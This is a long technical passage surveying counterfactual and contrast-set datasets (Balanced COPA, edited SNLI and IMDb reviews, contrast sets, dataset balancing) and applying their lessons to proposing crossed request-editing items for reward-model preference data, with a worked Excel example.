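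Five fluent English speakers wrote a second premise for each of the 500 training items. In one original premise, a stain came out of a shirt, and the cause is "I bleached the shirt" rather than "I patched the shirt". In the new premise, the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is the cause. The writers reused as much of the original wording as they could and kept the length and style similar. They also tried to keep words from the alternatives out of the new premise.

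Each alternative now wins once and loses once, so a model that sees only the alternatives cannot score above 50%. The majority vote of crowd workers was correct on 97% of a sample of the new items, compared with 100% of the originals. The workers agreed with each other less often on the new items, where the correct answer sometimes depended on a single word. For example, "I received a package in the mail" leads to curiosity, but "I received someone's package in the mail" leads to a trip to the post office.

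To measure the effect on training, the researchers split the unchanged COPA test set into easy items, which the model given only the alternatives got right in all three runs, and hard items, which were all the others.

| Model and training data | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original 500 items | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT, 500 balanced items | 76.8% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| BERT, all 1,000 balanced items | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
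| RoBERTa, original 500 items | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| RoBERTa, 500 balanced items | 87.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| RoBERTa, all 1,000 balanced items | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

Balanced training brought accuracy on the easy and hard items much closer together, which suggests that the models relied less on features of the alternatives as a shortcut. With the amount of data held equal, however, accuracy on the hard items, which lack that shortcut, rose by less than the variation between runs. It rose more when the balanced set was twice as large.

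*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) applied a similar design to arguments. Each item has a claim, a reason and two possible assumptions, called warrants, one of which connects the reason to the claim. BERT's best run scored 77%, close to the 80% average for untrained people. Its best run with only the warrants scored 71%. When only one warrant contained "not", choosing that warrant was right 61% of the time.

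Niven and Kao negated each claim but kept the reason and both warrants, which made the other warrant correct. A model that sees only the warrants therefore scores 50% on the original and negated arguments combined. BERT, trained on the original arguments and given the full input, fell to a best score of 53% and an average of 50%.

BERT rose above chance when the researchers also trained it on negated claims, but they attribute this to patterns in how claims and warrants are paired. For example, a model might learn to choose a warrant with "not" whenever the claim contains "not". This rule uses both parts of the input without requiring the model to understand the argument. Crossed preference items can have the same weakness. If every request for a plain explanation contains the word "simple" and the plain responses do too, a scorer can match the word and ignore the rest of the request.

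Researchers don't always need to write new questions. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched 7,611 existing multiple-choice questions for pairs in which each question's correct answer closely resembled a wrong choice in the other. They then gave both questions in a pair the same two choices, which were the two correct answers, so that each choice was correct for one of the questions. This produced a test set of 820 questions. As in Balanced COPA, a model that sees only the choices cannot score above 50%.

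Twelve language models, given the questions and the choices, ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the original questions. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that the best models did not reach the top by using shortcuts in the choices. A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has it. But the ranking would also stay the same if all twelve models relied on the choices to a similar degree. The search method suits short answers such as "rain" that recur across a dataset. Long chatbot responses rarely recur, so the method would find few crossed items in ordinary preference data.

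### Editing a text until its label changes

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit existing examples instead of labelling new ones. They began with IMDb film reviews labelled positive or negative. A review has no separate second part, but simple classifiers still used shortcuts, treating "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one.

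Workers received a review and its label, and revised the review to fit the opposite label while keeping it coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some inserted sarcasm or changed the rating, for example from 3 stars to 8. Others replaced descriptions, so that a "fascinating" film became a "highly expected" one. Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2%, and randomly kept one acceptable revision per review. This gave 1,707 pairs of reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

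Workers were told to avoid unnecessary changes but still had much freedom. The overlap between the words that two workers changed in the same review averaged 42% for the shortest reviews and 16% for the longest.

A review and the version edited by workers share most of their text but have opposite labels. If both versions of a horror film's review mention horror, the word no longer predicts the label. A classifier that used only the unedited words would get exactly one of the two versions right. Words that the workers change can still predict the label, so whether the design removes a given shortcut depends on how they edit.

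The researchers trained several classifiers, including BERT and a Bi-LSTM, a smaller neural network that reads text in both directions.

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original test | Bi-LSTM, revised test | BERT, original test | BERT, revised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
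| 3,400, half of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The Bi-LSTM trained on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones. Training on both kinds raised its accuracy on revised reviews to 92.0% and kept it at 81.5% on originals (81.7% in the paper's text). Doubling the number of original reviews instead helped much less on revised reviews, so the edits mattered more than the number of reviews. BERT, which had already been trained on a lot of other text, lost less accuracy on the revised reviews and gained less from training on them.

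A classifier trained on revised reviews has an advantage on a revised test because it can learn how these workers edit, so text from other sources is a fairer test. The researchers compared the combined training set with an equal number of original reviews, using five classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. The combined set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For example, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 85.1% with the combined set and 80.0% with the original reviews. Later studies found cases where edited data did not help.

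### Which half to edit

The same researchers also revised SNLI, whose inputs do have two parts, a premise and a hypothesis. For each original pair, some workers rewrote only the premise and others only the hypothesis, once for each of the other two labels. Three further workers checked the label of every new pair, and the researchers settled any disagreement. They discarded about 9% of the data, which left 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing, split evenly between new premises and new hypotheses.

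Each original pair has four revisions. Its hypothesis appears with three premises, one for each label. A model that sees only the hypothesis must give the same label all three times, so it is right exactly once.

This explains why a hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI got 69.0% of the original test pairs right but only 15.4% of the pairs with new premises, less than half of what guessing would achieve. Whenever the model was right about an original pair, it had to be wrong about both of the new pairs. It was right about one of the two only for the 31% of originals it got wrong, so its expected accuracy on the new pairs was half of 31%, or 15.5%.

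The new hypotheses don't impose this limit. The same model got 53.2% of them right without seeing any premise, while always guessing the most common label would have got 34.6% right. The workers who rewrote the hypotheses evidently left some of the same clues as SNLI's original writers.

Kaushik and colleagues then retrained the hypothesis-only model on the original pairs and all their revisions. It still scored 44.0% on the original pairs, but its accuracy on the revised pairs was 34.5%, about what guessing would give. That second figure is an average of 25.8% on the new premises and 43.2% on the new hypotheses. One likely reason for the difference is that each original hypothesis appears in training with all three labels, whereas each new hypothesis appears with only one, so words that give away the label of a new hypothesis remain useful.

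A team collecting preferences has the same choice between rewriting the request and rewriting a response. If annotators keep both responses and rewrite the request so that the other response wins, a scorer that sees only the responses cannot exceed 50% accuracy. If they keep the request and rewrite the losing response until it wins, the scorer could still pick the winner by recognising signs of rewriting.

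When BERT was given both sentences, training on the revisions made it more sensitive to the premise but somewhat less accurate on ordinary examples. After training on 8,300 original and revised pairs, it got 64.6% right on new premises, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of original pairs. Even training on all of SNLI gave only 54.3%. On the original test, the model scored 73.5% after training on the mixture and 77.8% after training on the equal number of original pairs.

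### Contrast sets and the consistency score

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that a single sound can change a word's meaning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to test examples in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is an existing test example and one or more slightly edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer. The researchers used contrast sets to test models and did not train on them.

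Language researchers familiar with each task, usually the dataset's creators, wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. They chose the edits without looking at a model's errors, so that the sets would not target one model's weaknesses. For a dataset where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs, they might change "two dogs" to "three dogs" or replace one of the photographs.

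Accuracy was lower on the edited examples in all ten datasets. The table shows five of these datasets. The last column gives the consistency score, which is the percentage of sets in which the model got every example right, including the original.

| Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
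| Which of two events came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Does an opinion support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

The edited examples were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not written the edits scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals.

Consistency is especially informative for crossed items because it distinguishes a response-only scorer from random guessing, even though both have 50% accuracy. A response-only scorer never gets both halves of an item right, so its consistency is 0%. A scorer that guesses independently on each comparison gets both right 25% of the time.

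Gardner and colleagues found a similar pattern in a grammar test. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program they tested got both sentences in such pairs right only 17.3% of the time. They concluded that it usually attached the phrase to the same word in both sentences, whatever came after "with".

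A larger set gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so scores from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. A high score also doesn't prove that a model understands the task, since experts can write only a few of the possible edits.

A contrast set can still let a model succeed with only part of the input, depending on which part the writers changed. In one set, the question is how often Tom drinks, and the proposed answer is "every other night". The writers changed only the passage, from one in which Tom is an alcoholic to one in which he has very healthy habits. A model that sees only the question and answer must give the same verdict both times, so it cannot get the whole set right. In other sets the writers changed the question, so a model that sees only questions could in principle get every member right.

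*Winoground* (2022) tests models that match images with captions. Each item crosses two images with two captions, just as a crossed item crosses two requests with two responses. The test has 400 items, according to *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022). Its text score gives credit for an item only if the model prefers the right caption for each image. Random guessing earns credit a quarter of the time. The consistency score for a crossed item is the same measure, with requests in place of images and responses in place of captions.

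Winoground's image score checks whether each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other image. A reward model should not have to pass the equivalent test, which would compare the same response's scores under two requests, because its scores are not comparable between requests.

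## Why did counterfactual data sometimes fail to help?

Training on edited SNLI pairs made BERT more sensitive to the premise, but the test edits came from the same group of workers as the training edits. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, asked whether the benefit carried over to text from elsewhere. They trained RoBERTa on three sets of data:

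- 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,700 original SNLI pairs and their edited versions
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs
- the 1,700 original pairs alone

The models were tested on MNLI, which poses the same task with sentences from ten other sources. Training on the edited set worked better than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on an ordinary set as large as the edited one, so the benefit probably came from having more data. An edited example also adds less variety than a new one, because it repeats most of the original. The edited set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

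On one test, models trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces the word "not" without changing the correct label. Huang and colleagues suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

### A valid feature that nobody edits

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) traces these failures to the narrow range of changes editors make. Invented film reviews can illustrate the argument. Each review comments on the acting and the plot, and reveals the film's genre. The acting comment matches the overall verdict in 70% of reviews, the plot comment in 80% and the genre in 75%, each independently of the others. The two comments are valid evidence, but genre is a shortcut, and on another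 website it matches the verdict only half the time.

The best classifier for the original reviews follows the majority of the three features. On the other website, both comments are right in 56% of reviews and exactly one is right in 38%. In that 38%, genre breaks the tie correctly half the time, so accuracy is 56% + 19% = 75%.

Now editors write a copy of every review with the opposite verdict, always by changing the acting comment. The new comment matches the new verdict 70% of the time, as acting comments usually do. The plot comment is unchanged, so it matches the verdict in 80% of the originals but only 20% of the copies, or 50% overall. Genre is also unchanged, so it matches in 75% of the originals and 25% of the copies, again 50% overall. The edits have removed the genre shortcut, as intended, but have also made the plot comment look useless.

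| What the editors change | What the best classifier follows | Accuracy on the other website |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Majority of acting, plot and genre | 75% |
| Acting comment | Acting | 70% |
| Plot comment | Plot | 80% |
| Both comments | Plot, which outweighs acting | 80% |

Editing only the weaker feature makes the classifier worse than not editing. Joshi and He prove a similar result for a linear model, where partial editing does harm if the edited features carry a small enough share of the valid signal. It helps if different editors change different features. If half the copies change the acting comment and half change the plot comment, acting matches the verdict in 60% of the combined data, plot in 65% and genre in 50%.

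The usual training loss may add to the problem. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, point out that a model can most easily separate an original from its edited copy by putting more weight on the words that differ. They added a second loss that also compares each example with unrelated examples that have other labels, so that the whole text differs. This beat the usual loss on three of four outside datasets for each task, sentiment analysis and natural language inference.

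Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits into six kinds to see whether real edits behave like the invented ones. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single kind, then tested it on several kinds. The first row below gives results for a model trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs.

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
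|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions did well on new edits of the same kind but did worse than the ordinary model on the other kinds shown. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category, transferred better but still fell short on edits involving numbers and negation.

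Transfer was better on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Substituting 683 word-replacement examples into a training set of 9,427 raised accuracy on examples with changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%. But training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on examples with replaced words. A narrow set of edits can therefore help with other kinds of change, but not reliably.

Joshi and He also varied the number of kinds of edits while keeping the SNLI training set at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more kinds. When they instead enlarged the edited set, it beat ordinary SNLI data only when it had fewer than about 2,000 examples. Their explanation is that more ordinary examples keep adding new valid features, whereas further edits mostly repeat the same ones.

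The choice of model mattered too. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with edited data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A stronger model may already learn from ordinary examples what the edits were supposed to teach it.

### Shortcuts that the edits add

Editors can also create shortcuts. In SNLI, most hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were already contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edits increased that majority. They then tested models on MNLI examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. Models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On the test with "and false is not true", the same two groups scored 49.6% and 57.5%, which supports Huang and colleagues'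 suspicion.

The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and hypotheses that reuse most of the premise's words. It is unclear whether this did any harm, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the relevant test.

These shortcuts are in the text that workers wrote, so in crossed items they could appear in the rewritten requests.

### Why film reviews came out differently

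Training with edited film reviews had helped models on text from other sources, even when compared with training on an equal number of original reviews. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) tried to explain why in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*.

Their explanation starts from a linear model in which one feature causes the label and a second is correlated with the first because they share a cause. Regression gives the second feature no weight if the first is measured exactly, but some weight if the first is measured with error, because the second then helps fill in the missing information. A classifier that represents the meaning of a review imperfectly may likewise rely on genre. Editing changes the causal feature while leaving the second fixed, which breaks the connection between the second feature and the label.

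One way to test this is to replace words with random ones before training. If editors change the causal words, replacing those words should lower accuracy most on text from other sources, while replacing the unedited words should lower it less there, or even raise it. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after replacing all the words of one type in the film reviews. The SVM is a simple linear classifier.

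| Classifier | Words replaced | Change on IMDb | Change on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | Unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | Unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The edited words clearly mattered more on Yelp, even though most of a review's words are unedited. But only the SVM improved when the unedited words were removed, so the strong form of the prediction failed for BERT. Kaushik and colleagues ran a similar test on SNLI, using words that people had marked as reasons for the label. Replacing the marked words cut BERT's accuracy on one part of MNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, while replacing the other words instead cut it to 70.8%. This is weaker evidence than the Yelp result because they kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and in many of those pairs the marked words outnumbered the others.

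The noise test shows that editors change useful words, but not that they change all of them, so it is compatible with Joshi and He's results. The two tasks probably differ in how much of the valid signal the edits cover. Words such as "excellent" and "awful" express a verdict on almost any product, so editing them resembles editing the plot comment in the invented example. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a verb, a number, a place or a negation, and a worker who prefers one kind of edit covers only a small part of that range.

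### How much balance is desirable?

If editors miss valid features and add shortcuts, one response is to set a stricter standard for the whole dataset. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in a test of language understanding, no single feature should carry any information about the label. By this standard, even "amazing" should appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, because negation or sarcasm can reverse its meaning.

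Human writers will not meet this standard without help. Suppose they discard half of the negative reviews containing "amazing" that they would otherwise have written. Two-thirds of the remaining reviews containing the word are then positive, and collecting more reviews from the same writers does not change that proportion. In general, if writers discard a fraction r of these negative reviews, the positive share is 1/(2 − r).

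Gardner and colleagues test for such features by comparing the share p of a word's n appearances that have a given label with the share expected by chance. With two equally common labels, the statistic is

z = (p − 0.5) / (0.5 / √n)

A word with 60% positive labels in 100 appearances has a z-score of 2. One with 52% in 10,000 appearances has a z-score of 4, so it is stronger evidence of a bias even though the bias is smaller. A list of only the most lopsided words would leave it out.

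They also derive a rule that edits to any given feature should reverse the label about half the time. The proof assumes that edits to different features are independent, which they acknowledge human editors cannot achieve. In the BoolQ contrast set, the median word was associated with a changed label 43% of the time, and most single-word biases disappeared from the edited questions. In the IMDb contrast set, the label always changed, and the edited reviews were as biased as the originals. One would expect this if "horror" stays in a review while its label flips, because the word then predicts the opposite label equally well in the edited reviews alone.

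In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing single words leaves some shortcuts in place, while balancing everything also removes the useful signal. They give a four-example training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the pairs and then judge "not very good" to be positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but also everything the model could learn about negation.

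A crossed item has the same structure, since only the combination of request and response predicts which response wins. Balancing the combinations too would mean labelling the technical explanation of vaccines as better for half of the seven-year-olds, which would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes every shortcut and still leaves something to learn.

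They also doubt that full balance is desirable. Someone who asks who the US president is, without giving a year, usually wants the current one, so a model needs default assumptions. They make an exception for social stereotypes. They suggest adding examples with richer contexts and letting models abstain or ask for clarification when the context is insufficient.

Much of this dispute is about what the data are for. Gardner and colleagues want to measure understanding, and accept that the word "amazing" is useful to a system that only classifies real reviews. A reward model also has to judge responses to vague requests, so it needs defaults such as preferring accurate answers. This is another reason to keep ordinary comparisons alongside crossed items.

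### Larger edits and generated edits

If small edits are too alike, larger ones might do better. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) kept the things a review sentence mentions, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and had a GPT-2 model adapted to the opposite sentiment write a new sentence around them. They then trained RoBERTa on sets of 8,173 sentences. Every set but the first included 2,203 edited sentences.

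| Edited sentences | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | IMDb contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% | 86.9% |
| Automatic antonyms | 77.6% | 94.2% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals | 78.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Written by people | 80.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% | 92.8% |

The larger edits beat the antonyms throughout, but the gains over no editing were modest outside film reviews. Adding more of them kept raising accuracy on the contrast set, while accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off. Results were worse when GPT-2 did not have to keep the original's content, so Howard and colleagues conclude that the best edits lie between a minimal change and a new text. Only about half of a sample of 50 sentences had changed sentiment, so the labels were unreliable.

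*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) got better results on natural language inference, where the human edits had disappointed. GPT-3 rewrote parts of the premise to change the label. Automatic filters removed edits that relied on common negation words or heavy word overlap, and a second model checked that the label had changed as intended. Human annotators agreed with the new label for 83% of a sample, about the same as for human edits, and the generated edits were far more varied.

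RoBERTa trained on 75,000 of these examples scored 79.1% on a dataset built from questions and passages, compared with 73.4% when trained on 100,000 ordinary SNLI pairs. On a stress test of distracting and noisy text, the scores were 76.3% and 69.5%. Variety may explain the gains, but so may the filters, the checking model's own knowledge of the task, or the choice of ambiguous SNLI pairs as starting points. Chen and colleagues could not afford to test every part separately.

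More recent results are mixed, and the gains are largest on tests that resemble the edits. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which concerns opinions about particular aspects of a product or service, adding checked edits raised ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% and performance on counterfactual pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. In *Macro* (2026), edits from a directly prompted language model lowered accuracy on two multilingual classification datasets by 0.8% and 2.2%, while edits from a model specially trained to write them improved it slightly. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports generally better accuracy on human-edited examples across languages in one of those datasets. The first two papers compare edited data with a smaller original set, so they don't show whether edits help more than the same number of new examples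 would.

### Predictions for preference data

A team could test for the narrow-edit problem directly in reward models by collecting two equally large sets of crossed items. In the first set, the paired requests would differ only in the reader's expertise. In the second, they would differ in expertise, purpose, length or format. If Joshi and He's finding holds for reward models, both models should do well on new items about expertise, but the first should do worse than the second on items about format, and perhaps worse than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. For example, if both requests in every item of the first set ask for fewer than 100 words, each response wins equally often under that limit, so those items don't train the model to check it, just as the edited reviews didn't train the classifier to use the plot comment.

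Researchers should spend as much money or annotator time on the ordinary comparisons as on the crossed items. The augmentation test in *Truth or Twist?* (2025) does not control for this, because its baseline is trained on 500 original examples and the other models are trained on the same 500 plus edited versions. A reward-model experiment should also use several amounts of data and more than one base model. Based on the SNLI results, crossed items should help most when there are few comparisons and the base model is weak. Ordinary comparisons may work as well or better as the amount of data grows or the base model gets stronger.

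The test requests should come from people who have not seen the editors' instructions, and should include changes the editors did not make. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses a severe version of such a test, training language models on data with a shortcut of known strength and then reversing the shortcut's link to the label. A simpler check for reward models is to add to the request a sentence that should not affect the choice, such as a polite closing. If every edited request in training reversed the winner, the model may change its preference after this addition too, much as the SNLI models reacted to an irrelevant "not". Gardner and colleagues' editing rule suggests including roughly as many edited requests that leave the winner unchanged as ones that reverse it.

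## What should annotators be asked to do?

A team can build comparisons around the request in four ways, which differ in the text people write and the text they leave alone.

In request editing, annotators keep two responses and change the request until the losing response wins, as Balanced COPA did with premises. The two requests share most of their wording, so a reader can see which change reversed the preference. Some losing responses would not win under any natural request close to the original, and the team cannot use those pairs.

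In request writing, people start from a response and write a new request that it fits better than the alternatives do. Zhou and Li used language models to write the requests. The writer isn't tied to the original request's wording, which helps with long and specific responses. But writers who can see the response tend to describe it, and a scorer can then match the description to the response. Zhou and Li's responses differ along five dimensions of style, such as formality and conciseness, so their requests mostly differ in the style they call for.

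In response exchange, people or models answer two nearly identical requests, and annotators judge both answers under both requests. The text is natural because nobody edits it, but one answer often suits both requests. *NaturalBench* (2024), a test of questions about images, had a similar problem with captions. It collected about 2,000 pairs of similar captioned images, and annotators discarded about 800 pairs because one caption could describe both images. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which presents a family of reasoning models, used half of this design. It gave a strong model a slightly off-topic version of a request and used the answer as the losing response. Because that answer never wins, a scorer that sees only the response can learn to mark it down. Judging both answers under the off-topic request as well would complete the crossed item.

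Response editing keeps the request the same and rewrites a response. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the winner to neutralise its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping the content, then measures how much its lead over the unchanged loser changes. A large change shows that the reward model was relying on a shortcut. This is a useful test, but response editing can't make the winning response depend on the request.

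### Why editing a response is not enough

Suppose a reward model that uses the request scores response A at 3 and response B at 1. An annotator corrects a mistake in B. The corrected version, B′, beats A, and the model scores it at 4. As with ordinary comparisons, a scorer that receives only the response can give the same scores, because each rewrite is a new response that can have its own score.

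The argument holds for any dataset in which each response appears under only one request. Take any reward model r, and let x(y) be the request that response y appears with. Then define a response-only scorer

s(y) = r(x(y), y)

This scorer reproduces every lead in the dataset, so it gives the same loss. A crossed item rules it out, because s would have to take two values for the same response.

A real scorer has to compute scores from features of the text, so editing responses can still have an indirect effect. If editing removes length as a shortcut, the request may be the most useful information left. Another shortcut may also remain, as happened with the rewritten SNLI hypotheses.

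| Design | What people write | Best accuracy for a response-only scorer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request editing | A changed request | 50% | The edit is unnatural or gives away the winner |
| Request writing | A new request for each response | 50% with two responses | The request describes the response |
| Response exchange | Answers to two similar requests | 50% if annotators judge both answers under both | One answer suits both requests |
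| Response editing | A changed response | 100% | The scorer ignores the request |

### A protocol for request editing

In 2024, Pitis and colleagues called for more open datasets with context annotations, preferably from people. Their own crossed items are machine-written. Three searches of arXiv, where most research in this field appears, found no human-collected preference dataset made of crossed items, though one may exist elsewhere or inside a company. The combination of seven steps below is therefore a proposal, though researchers have tried most of the steps separately, usually in other tasks. The running example is invented.

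**Step 1: Draw two competent responses from the same model.** Using one model stops a reward model from learning which chatbot people tend to like. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, instead pairs responses from two different models. Two answers from one model can be almost the same, so the team should generate several and choose two that take different approaches. Both must be good answers. Pitis and colleagues required this of their items, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* excludes any comparison for which an annotator marked neither response as valid.

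In the example, a user writes: "I have a list of about 2,000 customers in Excel, with their ID numbers in column A. Some customers are in there twice. How do I get rid of the repeats?" Both responses give a method that works. In Response A, the user opens the Data tab, chooses Remove Duplicates, ticks the ID column and presses OK. Excel then keeps the first row for every ID and deletes the others. In Response B, the user enters the formula =COUNTIF(A:A,A2)>1 in an empty column and fills it down, which marks every customer who appears more than once as TRUE. The user then filters for TRUE and deletes the unwanted rows by hand.

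**Step 2: Record the winner and the reason.** Written reasons are an established practice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) includes them for a general set of requests. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns what an AI agent should disclose, annotators also mark whether each response leaks sensitive information or omits something the task needs. Here, the editor uses the reason to decide what to change. The annotator prefers A because it removes the repeats in a few clicks, while B leaves the deleting to the user. The annotator should also say what would have to be true of the user for the other response to be better, a question this proposal adds. For this pair, B would be better if the user needed to look at the repeats before deleting them.

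**Step 3: Edit the request as little as possible so that the losing response wins.** The edited request must stay coherent, both responses must still make sense as answers, and the edit must not describe the winner's wording or format. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers similar rules for writing pairs of nearly identical sentences with the same two answer options but opposite correct answers. Each pair had to share at least 70% of its words, and word association alone was not supposed to settle the answer. Pitis and colleagues similarly told GPT-4 that a scenario should imply the criterion for judging the responses without stating it.

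The editor's first attempt replaces the final question with "Is there a formula that marks the repeats, so that I can filter for them?" B now wins, but a reviewer rejects the edit because the new question describes B, so someone who had never used Excel could pick B by matching the words "formula" and "filter".

The second attempt keeps the original request and adds a sentence before the question: "The sales team has to check each repeat before it goes." B should win because A deletes the rows before anyone has checked them. The new request has 42 words, 31 of them from the original, and doesn't mention a formula or a filter.

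**In step 4, the editor makes a control edit, which should leave the winner unchanged.** The editor returns to the original request and inserts a different sentence in the same place: "The sales team has to get the list before they leave." Response A should still win because it is quicker. The new sentence is as long as the previous one and starts with the same five words. Without this control, a reward model could learn that any extra sentence about colleagues reverses the preference. The control should also seem like it might matter, because an obviously irrelevant detail is easy to recognise.

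Such controls have precedents. In about half of the pairs in *PairPref*, the situation where a user's stored preference applies includes a distracting detail that doesn't stop it from applying. Zhou and Li add two paraphrases of each request, which should not change the ranking, but a paraphrase doesn't test how the model reacts to a new fact. Controls also fit the editing rule of Gardner and colleagues, who add that the share of reversals should not depend on which features people edit.

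With the control included, A wins under two of the three requests, so a scorer that sees only the responses can get 67% right by always preferring A. The simplest solution is to train on only the two edited requests. Each response then wins once, and both requests contain an editor's sentence, so a scorer can't use signs of editing to predict the winner. The original is still useful in test items, where the team can check that the control doesn't change the winner.

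**Step 5: Fresh annotators judge every pairing without seeing the intended label.** Each person should see only one of the three requests, because someone who sees two will notice the edit and guess its purpose. The order of the responses should be random. Blind checks like this are common. Sakaguchi and colleagues sent every question to three new workers and kept it if most of them chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the answer could not be guessed from the words near the blank alone. Only 68% of the questions passed.

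*PairPref* shows why annotators must judge an item again after any revision. It revised the situations in 107 of a sample of 200 pairs, and two annotators then judged all 200 without seeing the original labels. Both confirmed the intended direction for all 93 unrevised pairs. Of the revised pairs, they confirmed the intended direction for 87 and found the opposite direction for 16.

The annotators should be people rather than language models. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests when a chatbot should apply a user's stored preferences, first tried language models as labellers and found their judgements inconsistent where the answer depended on context.

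In the example, five people compare responses A and B for each version of the request. For the original, four choose A and one calls the responses about the same. For the reversing edit, all five choose B. For the control, four choose A and one chooses B, saying it is safer to look before deleting. The item passes the rule set out below.

**Step 6: Other annotators judge the responses without seeing the request.** This removes pairs in which one response is simply bad. If B's formula ended in ">0" instead of ">1", for example, it would mark every row as TRUE and be useless to anyone. Some earlier annotators might miss this error because B seems to suit a user who wants to check the rows.

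Annotators should report defects as well as a preference. If three of five people prefer A in general and nobody finds an error in B, the pair can stay, because the crossed item balances a general preference. Screening on preference alone can introduce a bias. *PairPref* showed a language model the request and four replies, but not the stored preference or the situation, and dropped a pair if the model chose the reply that followed the preference at least twice in three attempts. This removes pairs that lean towards that reply but keeps pairs that lean towards the others. Asking people to look for defects without seeing any request is a proposal that has not been tested directly.

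**Step 7: Checking for leaks with classifiers.** On complete two-request items, a classifier that sees only the responses must get exactly half the comparisons right. If it gets 56%, some items have lost a half, or the original requests have got back into the data. *NaturalBench* supports this design. GPT-3.5 was trained on half of the benchmark's questions and answers, without the images, and did no better than chance on the other half. The same procedure scored well above chance on six older tests.

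A keyword classifier tests for a different leak. The simplest version picks the response that shares more words with the request, and it would catch the rejected edit with "formula" and "filter". A second version uses combinations, such as a particular word in the request and the shorter response winning. Gardner and colleagues' z-statistic can rank these combinations. If "urgent" appears in 100 requests and the shorter response wins in 76 of them, z is 5.2. A team that checks 5,000 combinations will find some large values by luck. To keep the risk of any false alarm near 1%, it should require a z of about 4.6, instead of the 2.3 that is enough for a single check.

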